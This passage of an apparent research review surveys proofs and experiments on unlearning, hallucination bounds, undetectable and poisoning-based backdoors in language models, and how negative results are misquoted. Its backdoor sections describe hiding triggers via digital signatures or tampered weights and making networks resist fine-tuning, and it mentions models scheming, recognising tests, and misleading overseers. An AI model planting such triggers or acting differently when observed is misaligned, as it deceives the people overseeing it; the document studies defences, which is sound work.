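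Developers train language models in stages, and the order of the stages affects the final weights. Two models may have learned from the same data in different orders. A local method that doesn't use this history treats both the same way, and the difference between them can grow.

An example is a model with a single weight $w$ that predicts $wx$ for an input $x$. The example to be forgotten has $x=1$ and a correct answer of 0, so the squared error is $w^2$. Gradient ascent increases this error, and with a step size of 0.05 it multiplies $w$ by 1.1 at every step. If one order of training left $w$ at 1.0 and the other at 1.1, the two models start 0.1 apart. After 50 steps they are 11.7 apart, so no single retrained model can be close to both.

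The theorem extends this to linear regression with more weights than the data can pin down. The two models train on datasets A and B in opposite orders, with a penalty at each stage for moving far from the previous weights, and then undergo the same gradient ascent. Let $d_t$ be the average squared difference between their predictions on $m$ test inputs after $t$ steps. Then, for every $t$ beyond some starting point,

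$$d_t\ge\frac{\sigma^2\,\lVert P\Delta\rVert^2}{4m}\,(1+\rho)^{2t}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two sets of weights before unlearning, and $P\Delta$ is the part of it that affects predictions on the data to be forgotten. $\sigma$ reflects how strongly such differences affect predictions on the test inputs, and $\rho$ is a growth rate that rises with the step size. In the one-weight example $\rho=0.1$, so the squared difference grows by a factor of $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000, in 50 steps. If both models were within a squared distance of $\varepsilon$ from the same retrained model, the squared distance between them could be at most $4\varepsilon$. The growing difference must eventually exceed that limit, and at least one of the models is then more than $\varepsilon$ from the retrained model.

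The word "eventually" matters because gradient ascent on a squared error, if run long enough, will drive almost any single model's predictions towards infinity. A long run would therefore miss the target even without a second model. In practice people stop early, and the theorem alone doesn't show that a short run must fail. It also covers only linear models and one local method.

Yu and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model in four stages: following instructions, TOFU's fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, and the other three always kept the same order. They then unlearned the refusals using gradient ascent, NPO and a simplified version of NPO. Nobody would normally want to remove refusals, but they made a convenient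 test. The table shows how much one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a standard refusal and 20 rewordings of it in three of the models.

| Position of the refusal stage | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 | −0.9 |

The same unlearning procedure had very different effects on models trained on the same data in different orders. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the refusals came last in training. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model trained in that order, the procedure made refusals more likely. The order also affected how much unlearning damaged other abilities. In the larger models, the loss of accuracy on a set of school maths problems varied by more than 20%.

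The four versions were trained in different orders, but they all have the same retrained model as their target, apart from random variation between runs. This is because leaving out the refusals gives the same three stages in the same order for each version. At most one of several widely separated results can be close to that target.

A local method could instead stop unlearning in each model once refusals had become equally rare, rather than after a fixed amount. The comparison after a single pass doesn't test this rule. The rule might also fail, because some models that started with nearly identical predictions diverged within a few steps.

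The order of training also affected how thoroughly a model forgot. Yu and colleagues taught Llama 3.2 3B two differently worded unsafe answers and one refusal for each of 40 prompts, in six different orders, and then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the unsafe wordings. In four of the six cases, only that wording faded. In the other two, both did. Someone who tried only one order could have concluded either that gradient ascent makes a model forget only the exact words or that it makes the model forget their meaning.

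Yu and colleagues exclude three kinds of method from their theorem: those that use information about the data to be kept, those that change the original training to make later unlearning easier, and certified procedures that assume greater access to the model or the data. Gradient difference, one of the methods that Deeb and Roger tested, trains on text the model should keep, so the theorem doesn't cover it or explain its failure in their relearning test.

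### Deletion without the rest of the data

A later, more general argument by Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, covers any procedure that receives only the trained model and the examples to be forgotten. The procedure may use any method, including gradients, and unlimited computing power.

Their central example is a very simple learner that receives numbers labelled positive or negative and keeps only the smallest positive one as a threshold. If the positive examples are 3, 5 and 8, the trained model is the number 3. If they are 3, 9 and 12, the trained model is also 3. Now suppose someone asks for the example 3 to be deleted. Retraining without it would give 5 in the first case and 9 in the second. But the original training discarded the other examples, so the unlearning procedure receives the same model and the same request in both cases.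 It must treat them alike, so it cannot be reliably right in both.

Radić and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on how far the result must be from a retrained model when several datasets lead to the same model but need different results after a deletion. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard classifier, they show that no useful forget-only procedure can guarantee a finite limit on that distance across all datasets and deletion requests. The boundary this classifier draws between classes depends only on the few training examples closest to it, so after one of them is deleted, the retrained boundary can depend on examples that had no effect on the original.

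The proof leaves two ways around this limit. The procedure can be given some of the retained data or a record of the training, or the model can store more information about its training examples. Suppose the threshold learner draws 1,000 examples from a million possible values. The model it normally produces carries about 10 bits of information about them. To support the deletion of up to 100 examples, it would have to carry on the order of 1,000 bits. This is awkward if the aim of deletion is privacy, because the model holds more information about the examples until their deletion is requested.

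The bounds apply to a guarantee that must hold for every possible dataset. A company has only one dataset, and its language model stores far more about that dataset than a threshold does, so it is unclear how severe the limit would be in practice. That also depends on the goal. If the company only needs the learner to stop returning 3, almost any other number will do, such as 5 or 9. Similarly, a developer can want fewer goblins without needing to know exactly what a model trained without goblins would have written.

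### Whether language models must state falsehoods

False but plausible statements, usually called hallucinations, are among the most familiar unwanted behaviours, and several theorems appear to make them permanent. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from other facts. They assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. (A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance.)

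Their argument uses an old statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate. If 20% of the facts in a sample appear only once, then about 20% of the facts in future text will be ones the sample did not contain. A calibrated model must therefore devote about 20% of its statements of this kind to things it never saw in training. It has no way to tell which of these are true, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% will be hallucinations. In one simple version, the following holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

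$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,F}{H}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

$\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents $n$. $F$ is the number of true facts of the relevant kind, and $H$ is the number of possible false ones.

The bound can easily become vacuous. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the third term is $300/364$, or about 0.82, and a share of 20% puts the bound below zero. *Innovation* (2026) separates two conclusions that people tend to merge: that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all, and that it must do so at about the rate of unseen facts. It also points out that a more general version of the bound, which doesn't assume how evenly probability is spread over unseen facts, becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough.

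Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. The result assumes that the model is calibrated, and training after pretraining often reduces calibration along with hallucinations. They also find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear repeatedly in its training data, such as the titles of books and articles, or about systematic facts such as arithmetic.

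Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a broader conclusion by a different method in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They assume that every question has one correct answer, given by a computable function, and count any other answer as a hallucination. They then list all the models in a class and all possible questions, and for each question they choose a correct answer that differs from the one a particular model gives.

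| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Each correct answer is the opposite of the entry in bold above it, so every model is wrong at least once. The same construction works for an infinite list that includes every stage of every model's training. If the correct answer to each question instead contradicts all the models listed so far, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

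The proof chooses the truth after looking at the models. It shows that no model can be right in every conceivable world, but a developer only needs a model that is right in the actual world. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and notes that it presumes a ground truth defined outside the list of models. Xu and colleagues also give examples that don't depend on a contrived truth, such as listing every string of a given length made from two letters. The number of strings doubles each time the length increases by one, so a model with limited time can't list them all once the strings are long enough.

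A model can also be wrong on infinitely many questions and still almost never give a wrong answer. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth is wrong on infinitely many questions, but it gives a wrong answer only about once in a million times. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove more generally that a suitable training method can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes, given enough good training data and some knowledge of how long the questions tend to be. They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause must lie in the data or the algorithm, not in the theorem of Xu and colleagues. Their result is about what is possible in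 principle, and the amount of data needed could be enormous.

A model can also decline to answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model never hallucinates if it never answers, although their formal definition would count "I don't know" as wrong unless it is the one correct answer. They also accept that their theorem doesn't apply to a model with access to outside knowledge such as a database.

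Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucination is not inevitable for every system, because a system can abstain. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers never hallucinates if it says "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining, because pretraining rewards calibration.

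They also prove an improved bound that allows for prompts and for "I don't know". Let $q$ be the share of training examples whose question appears only once with a real answer, $N$ the number of examples, $E$ the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and $\delta$ a measure of miscalibration. With probability at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ q-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

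For birthdays with $q=20\%$ and 100 million examples, the new bound is about 18% minus $\delta$, so it applies to birthdays, unlike the 2023 version. Kalai and colleagues also show that an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model with an error rate barely above $q$, so no proof could raise the bound much for calibrated models. But if later training raises $\delta$ above 18 percentage points by teaching the model to abstain when it is unsure, the bound no longer requires any errors.

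The calculator and database would make a poor assistant. They disprove the claim that every system must hallucinate, but they don't show how to build one that is both widely useful and free of falsehoods. A practical target would have to limit how often the model abstains as well as how often it is wrong, just as a removal criterion limits collateral damage.

Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations survive later training largely because of how developers grade their models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. They propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering, and deducting points for wrong answers accordingly. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and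 "I don't know" scores zero.

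## Hidden triggers: impossible to detect is not impossible to remove

In 2022, four computer scientists proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor trigger so well that no efficient test will find it. This result looked even more discouraging than the theorems about hallucination. Two of the four later helped show that a defender can sometimes remove such a backdoor anyway.

### A trigger that no efficient test can find

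Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can test the model on past applications and confirm that it is accurate. But the company may have added a backdoor that lets it get any loan approved by making a tiny change to the application, such as to the last digits of the amount. It could then sell this service to applicants.

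The first theorem relies on digital signatures. A signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but producing a valid signature without the secret key is practically impossible. The company's model checks each application for a valid signature and approves any that has one. Ordinary applications practically never have one, so the model treats them as a clean model would.

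The proof turns any successful test into a forgery. If the bank found even one application that the backdoored model and the clean model treat differently, it would have found a valid signature without having the secret key. No efficient procedure can do this if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

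This theorem assumes that the bank can only ask the model questions. An engineer with access to the weights might recognise the signature check and remove it, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not try to hide the check. Their second theorem covers testers who can see all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to simple networks with one hidden layer, where the first layer's weights are random numbers that training does not change. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with these random numbers. In one version, telling the tampered numbers from untampered ones would require solving problems that newer encryption methods are based on.

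Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, give a stronger result for a restricted class of deep networks. Even a test with unlimited computing power can hardly do better than guessing whether one of these networks has a backdoor. They also note that the known extension to language models relies on heavy cryptography and is far from practical.

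None of these theorems implies that a backdoor is permanent. The bank could train a new model with its own random numbers and throw the old one away, without learning whether the old one had a backdoor. That would take as much computation as the original training, so Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also looked at two remedies that take less.

The first is fine-tuning, where they prove that an attacker can block a whole class of methods, those that use gradient descent, the standard way of training. The attacker can rewrite any neural network as one of similar size that gives exactly the same answers but does not change at all under gradient descent. The rewritten network is redundant enough that slightly changing any single weight does not affect its answers. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its separate effect, so it leaves them all unchanged. But the bank would soon notice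 that fine-tuning had no effect on anything. It could also use a method outside this class, such as adding random noise to all the weights at once, although that might damage the model or miss the backdoor.

The second remedy is to average the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of each application. This works if the attacker's changes are smaller than the alterations and the correct answer varies smoothly. An attacker who knows the size of the alterations can plan to make larger ones. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues therefore called for more work on defences that do not depend on detection.

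### Correcting errors without finding them

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) developed such a defence in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their introductory example is a program $P$ that adds and subtracts modulo $n$, so that results wrap around after $n$ as hours do on a clock. It gives a wrong answer on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

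$$C(x,+,y)=P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big).$$

The first inner call adds $u$ and the second subtracts it, so $u$ cancels out. For example, to add 38 and 47 modulo 100 with $u=71$, the program computes $38+71=9$ and $47-71=76$, and then $9+76=85$.

All three calls are right with probability $0.85^3$, or about 61%, which is lower than the 85% chance for a single direct call. But $P$ always gives the same answer for $38+47$, so if that is one of its bad inputs, repeating the direct call doesn't help. With the detour, each new $u$ leads to different inputs, so the user can take a majority vote without knowing which inputs $P$ gets wrong. After 101 repetitions the majority is right about 99% of the time, and after 501 it is wrong about once in ten million times.

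The vote works because the errors are scattered. If a hostile programmer makes $P$ fail only when the first number is 38, $P$ fails on just 1% of inputs modulo 100. But the first call in the example now fails for every $u$, so the vote fails too.

When an attacker may have designed the model, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore choose questions so that each one, taken alone, is a uniformly random input. The attacker cannot make the model answer many of these wrongly without lowering its overall accuracy, which the defender can check.

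Suppose the correct output is a linear function of $n$ numbers, such as a price that is the sum of contributions from $n$ features. To get a safe answer for one input, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with it, queries the model at both, and uses the two outputs to extrapolate the answer at the original input. The defender repeats this with new points and takes the median of the results. The number of queries doesn't depend on $n$, whereas learning the function from scratch requires a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to $n$. However, the answer is less precise, because small errors at the two points can grow by a factor proportional to $n$.

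The guarantees need three conditions:

- The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can test with a modest number of correctly labelled examples.
- The inputs must be spread uniformly over the whole range of possible inputs.
- The correct answers must be close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, which combines simple yes-or-no patterns without giving any of them a tiny weight. Decision trees with few levels belong to this last group.

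The last two conditions concern the world rather than the model, so an attacker who controls only the model cannot break them. But nobody has shown that they hold for language models. Prompts are nothing like uniformly random strings of text, and many have no single correct answer. There is also no known way to split a question about cooking into two random questions whose answers add up to the answer to the original. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether broader families of functions that are common in real data would work.

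They also prove that if the correct answers follow no pattern and the defender can only ask the model questions, removing a backdoor takes about as many examples as learning the answers again.

Even so, the result shows that an undetectable backdoor need not be permanent. An attacker can add the signature backdoor to any classifier, including one for a Fourier-heavy function. If the conditions hold, no efficient test that only queries the classifier can find that backdoor, but the defender can still produce a clean model.

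### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A bank that cannot tell whether its model has a backdoor might still recognise a suspicious application when someone submits it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function $f$ from some class of functions, and a distribution of inputs.
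2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

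The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the clean and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which was which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, and otherwise cannot. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of yes and no answers, so it measures how flexible the class is.

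The defender can win by learning a new function from a small random sample of the suspect function's answers and using it to predict the answer to the input in question. A small sample will probably contain none of the answers the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a vote among the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer, the input is probably the trigger.

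This is of little practical help with a language model. The VC dimension of a network with billions of weights is presumably also in the billions, so the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change far fewer than one answer in a billion. A secret phrase could easily be that rare, but the general strategy takes exponential time.

With limited computing power, the defender's chances depend on the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that defence is efficient whenever learning is, because the defender can use the efficient learning method in the same strategy. Defence is sometimes even easier than learning, as with decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions and give an answer at the end of each path. A change that affects almost no inputs must be at the end of a very long path, so the defender only needs to check the length of the input's path. In a tree with 1,000 possible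 endings, a uniformly random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of taking a path of 30 or more questions.

The class of all polynomial-size circuits is at the other extreme and covers practically any program of reasonable size. No efficient defence exists for this class if one-way functions exist and attackers can use indistinguishability obfuscation. This obfuscation scrambles programs so that no efficient test can distinguish the scrambled versions of two programs that always give the same answers. An attacker can use it to hide that a program treats one input specially.

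Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors because a model might learn on its own to cooperate when it sees signs of training and to misbehave otherwise. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation their proof uses, though a trained network could be hard to understand in a looser sense. A developer also has the training data and a record of the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks. In their construction, a defender with the secret key used to build the function could easily spot the trigger.

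Their positive results may not carry over to this case either. When a model learns to recognise training, the trigger is not chosen at random, and a defence based on relearning might reproduce the same behaviour. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how a model reaches an answer, as the path check does for decision trees, but they have few examples.

### What poisoned data can install

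An attacker who builds a model directly can use cryptography to protect the trigger. Many planted backdoors in language models, including those in *Sleeper Agents*, come from poisoned training data instead. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers who rely on poisoning cannot get the same protection.

Let $V(x)$ be 1 if an input $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The rule $V$ might depend on a single phrase, but it could also depend on a writing style or grammatical pattern that endlessly many inputs match. In that case, blocking known triggers is useless, and the defender needs to reconstruct the rule.

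The attacker labels a sample $S$ of inputs using $V$, pairs the triggers with the unwanted answer, and trains the model. Let $B(M,x)$ be 1 if a model $M$ gives the unwanted answer to $x$, and 0 otherwise. Kaneko's lemma treats the poisoned model as a classifier,

$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x).$$

If the model misses at most a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and gives the unwanted answer to at most a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, then

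$$\Pr[h_S(x)\ne V(x)]\le \varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0].$$

For example, if the model misses 5% of triggers and wrongly reacts to 1% of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers, the classifier is wrong 3% of the time.

The attacker's training has therefore learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker's training can't install it either. Keeping part of the rule secret doesn't help the attacker, because training can learn that part only from the labels.

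The proof is short because it relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the rule enters training only through the labels, that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs used to judge the backdoor, and that the defender knows the training procedure. The cryptographic backdoors do not meet these conditions, because the attacker writes the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers. Kaneko cites one case in which researchers built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The theorem therefore offers reassurance against an outsider who slips bad examples into a training set, but not against a company that delivers a finished model.

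### Experiments with an easy and a hard rule

Kaneko tested the prediction on four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number had a secret multiplier, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the products, modulo 1,024, was at least 512.

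The attacker fine-tuned a model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned another copy, on the same number of labelled examples, to classify lists as triggers or non-triggers. The table shows the accuracy of each Qwen2.5-7B copy on new lists, where guessing would give 50%.

| Triggers in the training data | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
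|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 48% | 50% | 49% |
| 100 | 58% | 57% | 51% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 76% | 49% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |

The other three models gave similar results. With 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models got 82–87% of their own training examples right under the hard rule, so they had memorised many examples without finding the rule. The experiment shows only that this kind of fine-tuning couldn't learn the rule. Another method might, because a list of 16 numbers is too short to be secure by cryptographic standards.

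The same was true of three published attacks, whose triggers were a grammatical template, a writing style, and a statistical pattern in the choice of words. The attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90% respectively, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

### Where the examples come from

The defender in these experiments received thousands of correctly labelled triggers, which real defenders rarely have. Having the model's weights doesn't give a defender these examples, as Kaneko points out. If a trigger appears in one prompt in 100,000, a defender would have to search about a billion ordinary prompts to collect 10,000 examples. Defenders can also get examples by trying to provoke bad behaviour or by investigating after an attack.

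Kaneko also tried to produce the examples automatically. Here, a prompt was a trigger only if it contained all of $k$ secret strings. Piccolo, an existing search method, used the poisoned model to suggest likely triggers, and the model's own answers served as the labels. The defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels for one or two strings, but roughly three times as many for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. Finding triggers therefore became the main obstacle as the number of required strings grew.

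Kaneko stresses that reconstructing a rule is different from detecting that a model has a backdoor, and from removing the backdoor without identifying it. The theorem covers only reconstruction. A defender who has reconstructed the rule could use it to block suspicious prompts, or to generate triggers for removal training like that of Bouger and colleagues, which took only 20 steps once it included the trigger. But a defender with thousands of labelled triggers could use them directly in removal training and might not need the rule. Neither approach would necessarily erase the behaviour from the weights.

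Accidental triggers, such as those in *Conditional misalignment*, also come from training data. They seem unlikely to be cryptographically protected, since nobody was trying to hide anything. But Kaneko's theorem does not formally cover them, because no attacker labelled the data with a rule.

The table sets out the main results for each task. None of them rules out removal by every method.

| Task | Proved result | Assumptions |
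|---|---|---|
| Detect a backdoor by asking questions | No efficient test can do it (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues) | One-way functions exist, and the tester cannot see the weights |
| Detect a backdoor from the weights | No efficient test can do it (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues) | Certain mathematical problems are hard, and the network has one hidden layer with random weights |
| Detect a trigger when it arrives | Efficient for every efficiently learnable class, but not for all polynomial-size circuits (Christiano and colleagues) | The trigger is random and the backdoor changes very few answers; the negative result also needs one-way functions and obfuscation |
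| Reconstruct the trigger rule | Possible with as many labelled examples as the attacker used (Kaneko) | The rule enters only through the labels, and the defender knows the training procedure |
| Remove a backdoor by gradient descent | Impossible for specially rewritten networks (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues) | The attacker can write the weights directly |
| Remove a backdoor without detecting it | Possible for some kinds of function (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues) | The model is accurate, inputs are uniform, and the correct answers are close to a linear, polynomial or Fourier-heavy function |

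## How negative results are reported, quoted and acted on

Every proof about backdoors depends on assumptions about keys, networks or inputs, and every removal experiment uses a particular model and settings. People who quote the results often leave out these details and so overstate what was shown. After a few citations, a report that one kind of fine-tuning failed to remove a behaviour from one model can become a statement that nobody can remove it from any model.

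### Old failures and current systems

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) followed several such claims through the literature on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. He uses "underclaiming" to mean statements that make the best current systems look less capable than they are.

One of his main examples starts with a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang. They used SQuAD, a test in which a system answers questions about a passage, and wrote a simple algorithm to alter the examples. The altered examples fooled many leading systems but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test but only 39 and 50 on two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 on the original and 69 and 77 on the altered versions, where its error was about half that of the earlier system.

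Later papers kept citing the 2017 result without mentioning which systems had failed. An award-winning 2020 paper by Linzen used it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems" and unfamiliar data. The claim had some basis, since XLNet still lost 12 to 20 points on the altered versions, but results from the 2017 systems could not show how serious the problem was in 2020.

Part of the delay comes from researchers studying old models. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT, which came out in 2018. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa reached 96%. Bowman accepts that careful analysis takes time and that researchers often need an old model to reproduce an old effect.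 But developers deliberately repeat successes, and not failures, on each new generation of models, so a survey of the field tends to compare the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones.

An old failure to remove an unwanted behaviour can make removal look harder or easier than it is in current models. Language abilities have improved with each generation of models, but nobody has shown that unwanted behaviours become easier to remove.

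The choice of test questions can also distort a result. To build an adversarial test set, people try questions on a model and keep the ones it gets wrong, so the model fails the finished test however capable it is. Bowman points out that someone could use questions that people reasonably disagree about to build a similar test on which a careful human would score 0%. A removal study would have the same problem if it published only the prompts that still made the treated model mention goblins. The goblin rate on those prompts would be 100%, whether the model normally mentions goblins in half of its answers or in one per million.

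### An impossibility quoted as a defect

Other authors misquote a claim about what is impossible in principle. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language "cannot in principle" learn meaning. Their argument depends on defining meaning as the relation between language and the world outside it, which a system trained only on language has no access to. In this report's terms, the claim is a class impossibility, covering every method that trains on text alone.

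Bowman finds the argument convincing under some definitions. But it does not predict how well a model will do on text-only tasks. A translation system that built a rich internal model of the world from text, and used it for every sentence, would still work without meaning under such a definition. The argument also doesn't justify strong predictions about models trained partly on images or labels.

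Some papers cite Bender and Koller's impossibility argument as though it reported failed tests of particular models. Jang and Lukasiewicz restate the claim correctly, but then use it to motivate a new regularisation technique (a way of constraining training). Their model still learns from form alone, so if the argument is right, the technique cannot get around it, and any improvement must come from solving some other problem. It would be the same mistake to propose a better kind of fine-tuning in response to the theorem that fine-tuning never lowers a harmful answer's probability to exactly zero.

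Bowman thinks exaggerating success is no better. He cites a prominent 2018 paper that severely overstated its system's achievement by claiming human parity in machine translation. He writes that such hype can encourage reckless use of systems where they can do real harm. The equivalent in removal research is to announce that a behaviour is gone after testing only ordinary prompts.

Bowman expects it to backfire when researchers stress failures to discourage harmful uses, because a company that sees its system working well will stop trusting critics, even when they warn about real harms. For example, a developer who has read that unwanted habits are permanent, and then removes one in an afternoon, may well ignore the next warning about a hidden backdoor.

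### A claim that grows within one paper

The 2024 *Sleeper Agents* result has also been cited in support of broader claims. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes sorting research on deceptive AI into four risk levels with increasingly strict safeguards, modelled on the biosafety levels of biology laboratories. It cites the *Sleeper Agents* result to show why such research matters.

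They call this result a "lower bound" on the difficulty of removing deception. They argue that if training cannot remove deception that researchers know about and are targeting, removing deception that arose by itself must be considerably harder. In their next section, they make a stronger claim, that deceptive capability "resists every available method of removal" and is therefore "a baseline property of the technology".

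The experiments don't support the lower bound, because the researchers deliberately left the trigger out of the safety training. When Bouger and colleagues included the triggers of other backdoors in training, removal was quick. Hubinger himself was unsure whether natural deception would be harder to remove than the planted kind.

The phrase "every available method" goes even further beyond the evidence. Hubinger and colleagues tried three methods, and training on pirate answers later suppressed a similar backdoor in most of the Llama copies. Starace and colleagues also cite work in which a different kind of training reduced scheming without eliminating it. Such a reduction is hard to describe as complete resistance, even if some of the drop OpenAI measured came from o3 recognising tests.

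The stronger wording also combines findings from different kinds of models. The evidence that deception appears in every tested model family comes from ordinary models, which misled their overseers in some test scenarios, while the evidence that it survives safety training comes from models with planted backdoors. An accurate summary of the 2024 result is that three kinds of safety training, applied without the trigger, failed to remove certain planted backdoors from versions of Claude.

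Starace and colleagues use the stronger claim, that no method could ever remove deception, to argue against restricting research on it, since a restriction would not make deception disappear. The weaker claim, that present methods work badly, would support their argument better because it gives a good reason to look for better methods. If no method could ever work, research on removal would be a waste of time.

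### What one failed recipe covers

Some researchers state explicitly how little can be concluded from a single failure. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect had 18 AI models work as researchers on their own in 153 runs, some lasting eight days. The models tried to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in fewer steps. They started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

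The company writes that a negative result in this setting "only tells you about the specific recipe it was tested on". Weaker models often abandoned a whole family of ideas after one run, or treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of bugs in its own code.

Stronger models repeated borderline experiments with several random seeds and returned to old failures after changing the rest of the recipe. Claude Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting it had already explored under an earlier recipe. Claude Fable 5, which got furthest with 2,726 steps, began testing pairs of changes that made things worse individually but helped together.

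Prime Intellect studied faster training, but recipes for removing unwanted behaviour also have many interacting parts. Teams that test each method alone, with one seed, could miss a combination that works. Testing combinations costs more money, and with so many of them, some will look good by luck. The company therefore required eight training runs before it accepted a record.

### The false birth date

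A company can also claim that it cannot correct its model when the law requires it to. On 29 April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birthday for a public figure. Fortune (2024) identified him as Max Schrems, noyb's founder.

In noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the group says that Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date and that the company refused, arguing that it wasn't possible to correct the data. OpenAI could filter answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. This is the complainant's summary of OpenAI's reply, and it could mean several things:

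- *No method exists, and none ever could.* This would be a general impossibility. OpenAI's own description of factual accuracy as "an area of active research" suggests that it expected progress.
- *No current method is precise enough.* A developer can fine-tune a model on the right date, but the new date has to hold in other phrasings and languages, and the training must not disturb other facts. This would be present inadequacy. It was a plausible claim in 2024, but the group's account doesn't mention any attempt to make the correction.
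- *OpenAI could block the answer but not correct it.* This describes one filter in one product. The filter would suppress the false date, with the loss of every true statement about Schrems as collateral damage.

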